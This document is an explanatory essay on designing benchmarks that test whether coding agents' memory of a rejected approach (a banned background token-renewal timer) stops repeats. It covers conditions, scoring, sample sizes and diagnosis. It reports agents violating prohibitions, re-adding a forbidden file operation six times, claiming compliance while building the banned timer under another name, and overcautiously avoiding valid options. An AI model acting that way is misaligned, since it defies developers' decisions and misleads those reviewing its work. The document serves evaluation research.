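NP-Bench, a benchmark for teams of coding agents, includes a small experiment with one rejected option. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built a project with two equivalent sign-in modules that offered the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh session then had to choose a module to import.

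Without the record, agents chose the unapproved module in all five runs, a repeated-mistake rate of 1.00. The rate fell to 0.00 with the record, and the result was the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model has no advantage here because it can't infer an arbitrary decision it hasn't been given.

Five runs are enough to show that the record had an effect, but too few to show how large it was. By the method Muku uses elsewhere for confidence intervals, no mistakes in five runs is compatible with a true mistake rate of up to 43%. The agents without the record called the choice "a genuine tie", yet all ten chose the unapproved module. If they had picked at random, that would happen about once in 1,000 experiments, so something in the setup probably made that module the more natural choice.

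The experiment leaves out most of what makes a rejection hard to follow:

- The approved module was just as good, so agents gave up nothing by obeying. An agent that obeys the ban on the timer has to find another way to remove the pause.
- The task was the decision itself, which makes a search for the record easy. A request to remove a pause doesn't mention timers.
- The decision was always valid and always relevant, so an agent that obeyed every record without thinking would have had a perfect score.

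Muku's two-session test is a good first check that a record can reach an agent and change what it does. A fuller test can keep the two sessions and use a harder case.

### Choosing a rejected option that agents want

The first step is to run the task without memory and see what agents build, because a record can't reduce repeats of an approach they never choose. Suppose 20 agents are asked to remove the pause and eight build a background timer with no lock. The repeat rate is 40% (95% interval roughly 22% to 61%), which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If only one of the 20 builds the timer, the team should test another rejection, such as the 24-hour token.

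*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) shows how much the choice of test tasks matters. It compared answers with and without a memory in 1,157 pairings of memories and tasks, and found no difference in 84.8% of them. When the researchers chose tasks that the memory should help with, it helped in 36.0% of pairings, compared with 9.4% when they chose tasks at random.

The runs used to choose the case shouldn't count in the final result. If a team tries ten rejected options and keeps the one with the highest repeat rate, that rate was probably partly due to luck. Measuring it again in new runs without memory avoids this problem.

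*DolphinBench* (2026) recommends that a memory test require an action, be solvable with perfect memory and be unsolvable without it. The last condition is too strict for a rejected approach, because an agent with no record of the rejection may avoid the timer by chance or good judgement. It is enough that many agents without the record choose the timer. Agents must also have an acceptable alternative, or the test will partly measure whether they stop when they can't finish. Here, an agent could renew the token just before a request, using a lock to make other requests wait.

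The project must not reveal the rejection in any other way. Mishra and Mishra used a program to check that the fact an agent had to remember appeared nowhere in its instructions or starting data. For the timer, the team would search the code, comments, tests and git history for the race condition and the failed exports.

### Recording the rejection and starting again

In the first session, a developer tells the agent that the timer made two of 20 exports fail and that the export service must not use a timer. The agent saves what it would normally save. The test program then closes the session, restores the original code and starts a new session that has access only to the memory store.

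Restoring the code matters because work left over from the first session may affect the second. In early trials by Mishra and Mishra, some agents paid out a refund in the session when they were only supposed to learn the amount, so the later session looked successful before it began. The researchers then counted a success only if the agent completed the action during the session being tested. Similarly, if the first session left a half-built timer in the code, the second agent would be more likely to finish it.

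To compare wordings, the program replaces the agent's own note with a fixed text before the second session and loads it into the context window. There are four conditions:

| Condition | What the new session receives |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Bare ban | "Export service: never renew login tokens on a background timer. The settings page uses the same blue as the home page, and both load their icons from one shared folder." |
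| Ban with its reason | "Export service: never renew login tokens on a background timer. The login server cancels the old token at once, and 2 of 20 test exports lost a token in use." |
| Irrelevant text | "Help page: list every keyboard shortcut once, in alphabetical order. The settings page uses the same blue as the home page, and both load their icons from one shared folder." |

Each text has about 30 words, so length can't explain a difference in results. The sentence about colours and icons pads the bare ban to the length of the ban with its reason. Comparing those two would show whether a reason makes agents more or less likely to follow a prohibition, which the compliance studies left open.

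A control run with irrelevant text shows whether adding any note changes the agent's work. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 coding tasks, three models' success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower with a passage of everyday sentences than with no added text. The differences could be due to chance, and the researchers did not match the passage's length to that of the useful memories. Still, a team that compares a ban only with an empty memory can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of extra text.

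The test needs a condition without memory even if the team has already seen an agent fail. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, agents that tried again with no information about their earlier attempt fixed 29.8% of the bugs they had failed to fix. A team that tested only agents given a lesson would have credited the lesson with fixes that retrying alone would have produced.

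### Three worlds

The team then runs all four conditions in three versions of the project:

| World | The facts | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The ban holds | The login server cancels an old token as soon as it issues a new one. | The agent builds the rejected timer. |
| The ban has lapsed | The server now keeps old tokens valid for a minute. A newer decision in the project's documents allows the timer, but nobody has updated the memory. | The agent avoids the timer because of the old ban. |
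| The ban never applied | The request concerns a reporting service, where each worker has its own token. | The agent avoids the timer because of a ban on another service. |

The request has the same wording in every test scenario. Mullick and Tüzün similarly asked the same question of three versions of a memory store. The scenario with the lapsed ban resembles Nakayashiki's case in which a newer record withdraws a prohibition.

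In the world where the ban has lapsed, the newer decision must explicitly withdraw it. If the server had changed but the team had not withdrawn the ban, an agent would be right to keep obeying it. The agent must also be able to open the document recording the newer decision, since it can't reasonably be blamed for missing something it had no way to read. The note names the export service because a ban on all timers would also cover the reporting service, and an agent that avoided a timer there would be correctly following the ban.

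*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly tests how agents use memories of users' preferences. Some of its tasks require the agent to use a preference, while others require it to ignore one that belongs to a different context or that the user has since changed. An agent that always uses memory or always ignores it gets a low score.

### Scoring what the agent does

The score should come from the code rather than the agent's description of it. An agent may say it is following the team's decision and then build the timer under another name, or it may mention the timer only to explain why it chose something else.

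An earlier test by Muku seemed to show that agents followed a recorded decision in 70% of runs under one condition and 100% under another. However, the scoring program looked for certain word patterns and had marked correct replies as wrong. When Muku scored structured output instead, the difference disappeared. The experiment with the two modules used the actual import line.

For the timer, the behavioural test with a fake login server can detect any early renewal that cancels a token in use. A person or program also has to classify the approach, because the rejected timer is only one way to cause that fault. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, similarly counts exact copies of a failed call separately from calls that differ only in spacing or argument order. In the timer test, a renamed timer should count as a repeat. Renewal on every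 page load needs its own count because it is a different approach with the same fault. A timer with a lock also needs its own count because it violates the ban's wording but avoids the fault.

The team should also decide whether to count attempts that the agent later removed. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes an agent that put the same prohibited file operation back six times before any training finished. Checking only the final code would miss much of the waste in a case like that. The simplest solution is to report two rates, one for the final change and one for anything the agent tried.

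Some agents will ask whether they may use a timer. This counts as neither a repeat nor a refusal, and the test should give a scripted reply that is true in the scenario, such as "the ban still applies". The score then depends on what the agent does next, and the number of questions is reported alongside it.

### Two error rates

The repeat rate is the share of runs in which an agent chooses an approach that was validly ruled out:

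repeat rate = runs with the rejected timer / all runs in which the ban holds

The false avoidance rate is the share of runs in which an agent avoids a good approach because of a record that does not apply or no longer holds. A single run can't show why an agent avoided the timer. The team can estimate the rate by comparing conditions in the same world:

false avoidance rate = share that choose the timer without memory − share that choose it with the record

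If 40% of agents without memory build a timer, and 10% of agents that remember a lapsed ban on timers do, the false avoidance rate is 30%. The 60% that don't build a timer even without memory would have avoided it anyway. The false avoidance rate can't exceed the share of agents that would have chosen the option without memory, which is another reason to pick an option that agents often choose.

The following figures are invented. They show the share of runs in which three kinds of agent build the timer:

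| Agent | The ban holds | The ban has lapsed | The ban never applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no memory | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Obeys every ban | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks whether the ban applies | 4% | 36% | 38% |

If the team tests only the world in which the ban holds, the agent that obeys every ban looks perfect, and the one that checks looks slightly worse. The agent that checks does better in the other two worlds, where its false avoidance rates are 4% and 2%, compared with 40% in both for the obedient agent. With 100 runs in each world, the obedient agent makes 80 errors in total, the agent that checks makes 10, and the agent without memory makes 40.

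Adding up the errors this way assumes that the three worlds are equally common and that every error loses the same amount of time. If a retry loses six hours and avoiding a good timer loses two, as estimated earlier, obeying every ban is better than having no memory when the ban holds in more than a quarter of the relevant sessions. If avoiding a good timer loses ten hours, the ban has to hold in more than 62.5% of them. A team should therefore report the two rates separately and weight each by the time it loses to that kind of error.

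Stetsenko's proposed trial of Lore would also need to measure the false avoidance rate, because useful records and overly cautious agents could each reduce repeated proposals.

### How many runs

Agents don't always do the same thing when given the same task. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) gave a small coding model 98 tasks with and without an automatic reminder of its last finding. Repeating a task under the same conditions changed the outcome about one time in five. The reminder made no measurable difference, and an apparent effect in some runs did not recur in others.

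The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the team expects the ban to reduce the repeat rate from 40% to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of runs in each condition, or arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

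Here p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.3. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.42, or 1.270, and the second is 0.84 × √0.40, or 0.531. The square of their sum is about 3.24, and dividing by 0.2² gives 81.1. The team therefore needs about 82 runs per arm.

| Repeat rate without the record | Repeat rate with it | Runs per arm |
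|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 23 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

In three of these rows, the record halves the repeat rate. Detecting that effect takes 23 runs per arm if agents usually choose the rejected option, but 435 if they seldom do. Detecting a 10-point difference takes more than four times as many runs as detecting a 20-point one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found the same pattern for whole benchmarks. Detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine complete runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36.

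Testing four conditions in three worlds takes 12 arms of 82 sessions each, or 984 sessions. At 12 minutes per session, the average for an agent without memory in *REM*, that is 197 hours of agent time, although many sessions can run at once. A team can start with fewer arms. For example, testing two conditions (no memory, and the ban with its reason) in two worlds (one where the ban holds and one where it has lapsed) takes 328 sessions.

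The team should also choose its main comparison before it looks at the results. With several comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck rises above 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among three comparisons would raise the required sample size from 82 to about 109 runs per arm.

A small number of runs can reveal a serious problem. If five out of ten agents build the timer even though the ban is in their context window, the record clearly isn't enough. A clean result is less informative, because if the true repeat rate were 14%, 20 runs would still contain no repeats about 5% of the time.

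### One case or many

Even 82 runs per arm with the timer would show only how agents treat that one rejection. To learn how agents treat rejected approaches in general, the team needs many different cases. Extra runs of the same case add less information than their number suggests, because their outcomes are correlated. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, the correlation between retries of the same failure was 0.40. Of 181 failed repairs, 63 stayed unsolved under all five conditions and 17 were solved under all five.

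The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is that correlation. With eight runs per case, the factor is 3.8, so the team needs 312 runs over 39 cases instead of 82 runs. With two runs per case, the factor is 1.4, and the team needs 116 runs over 58 cases. These numbers apply if each arm has different cases. The team needs fewer runs if every arm gets the same cases, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

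The analysis should treat cases, not individual runs, as the independent units. *VibeMemBench* runs each task four times under each condition and keeps those runs together when it estimates uncertainty. Treating its 444 runs per condition as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

### Finding out where the record failed

Suppose agents that save and search for their own notes still build the timer in 28% of runs. That number alone doesn't show what to fix. For each run with a repeat, the team can ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no":

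| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Was the rejection written down? | The memory store at the end of the first session |
| Did it survive? | The store just before the second session, and any summary made since |
| Was it retrieved? | The text the model received before it chose an approach |
| Was it followed? | The code the agent wrote |

Stopping at the first "no" avoids counting the same failure twice. *EvalMem* (2026), a method for diagnosing memory systems, does not count a retrieval failure if the system never stored the fact. Similarly, it makes no sense to blame an agent for violating a ban that never reached its context window.

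The first question is whether the agent wrote the constraint down. Searching for the word "timer" isn't enough to answer it, since the note may have lost the part that matters. In a case from *MemDoctor* (2026), the researchers removed a number from a stored record, leaving only that a change had cut delivery times "by a significant amount". The model gave that vague answer and, when asked to review it, found nothing wrong, because the answer matched the record. A separate check then detected that the amount was missing from the record, and the system restored it from the original conversation. A note that timers "can cause problems" similarly leaves out which timers and what went wrong. There may also often be no note at all, since agents in Saha's runs hardly ever saved one.

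In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) placed facts and standing rules among the coding tasks in long sessions. They then checked by program whether the agent still knew or followed them, and noted whether a compaction had happened in between. They recognised a compaction by a drop in prompt length of more than 25% and more than 10,000 tokens from one request to the next. A team that can log a commercial agent's requests can use the same sign, even when the product doesn't announce its compactions.

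A retrieval check should cover when the ban appeared in the agent's context as well as its wording. If the ban appeared only after the agent had edited the renewal code, the result should be "no", or at least "too late".

To judge whether an agent followed a record, *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) first checks whether the record was relevant and accurate, then whether the agent acted on it or only mentioned it. The order matters in the lapsed world, where the ban no longer applies, because an agent that reads the ban, checks it and builds the timer has used its memory well.

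The team shouldn't rely on one general question to a model for the whole diagnosis. *MemDoctor* told a model that its answer was wrong and asked which stage had failed, and the model chose the final answer in 74% of cases. Repairs based on this diagnosis fixed 32% of failures on questions that weren't yes-or-no, about the same as answering again more carefully (31%). An early version that checked one stage at a time fixed 60%.

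Experiments can support the case-by-case diagnosis. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, run the same test three times, replacing more of the memory system each time. First the agent uses its own notes and its own search. Then a program finds the right notes for it, and finally the program supplies the relevant part of the original history. The program also supplies similar but wrong entries in both cases, so the agent still has to tell them apart. With invented figures for the timer, the results might be:

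| What the agent receives | Repeat rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40% |
| Its own notes, through its own search | 28% |
| The right notes from its own store | 20% |
| The developer's original rejection | 6% |

Better search would reduce the repeat rate by 8 points, and notes as good as the original would reduce it by another 14. In the remaining 6%, the agent had the full rejection and still built the timer. This team should improve how its agents write and keep their notes before it buys a better search tool. If the last two rows were both 26% instead, neither change would help much, and the team would do better to add a test that blocks the faulty renewal.
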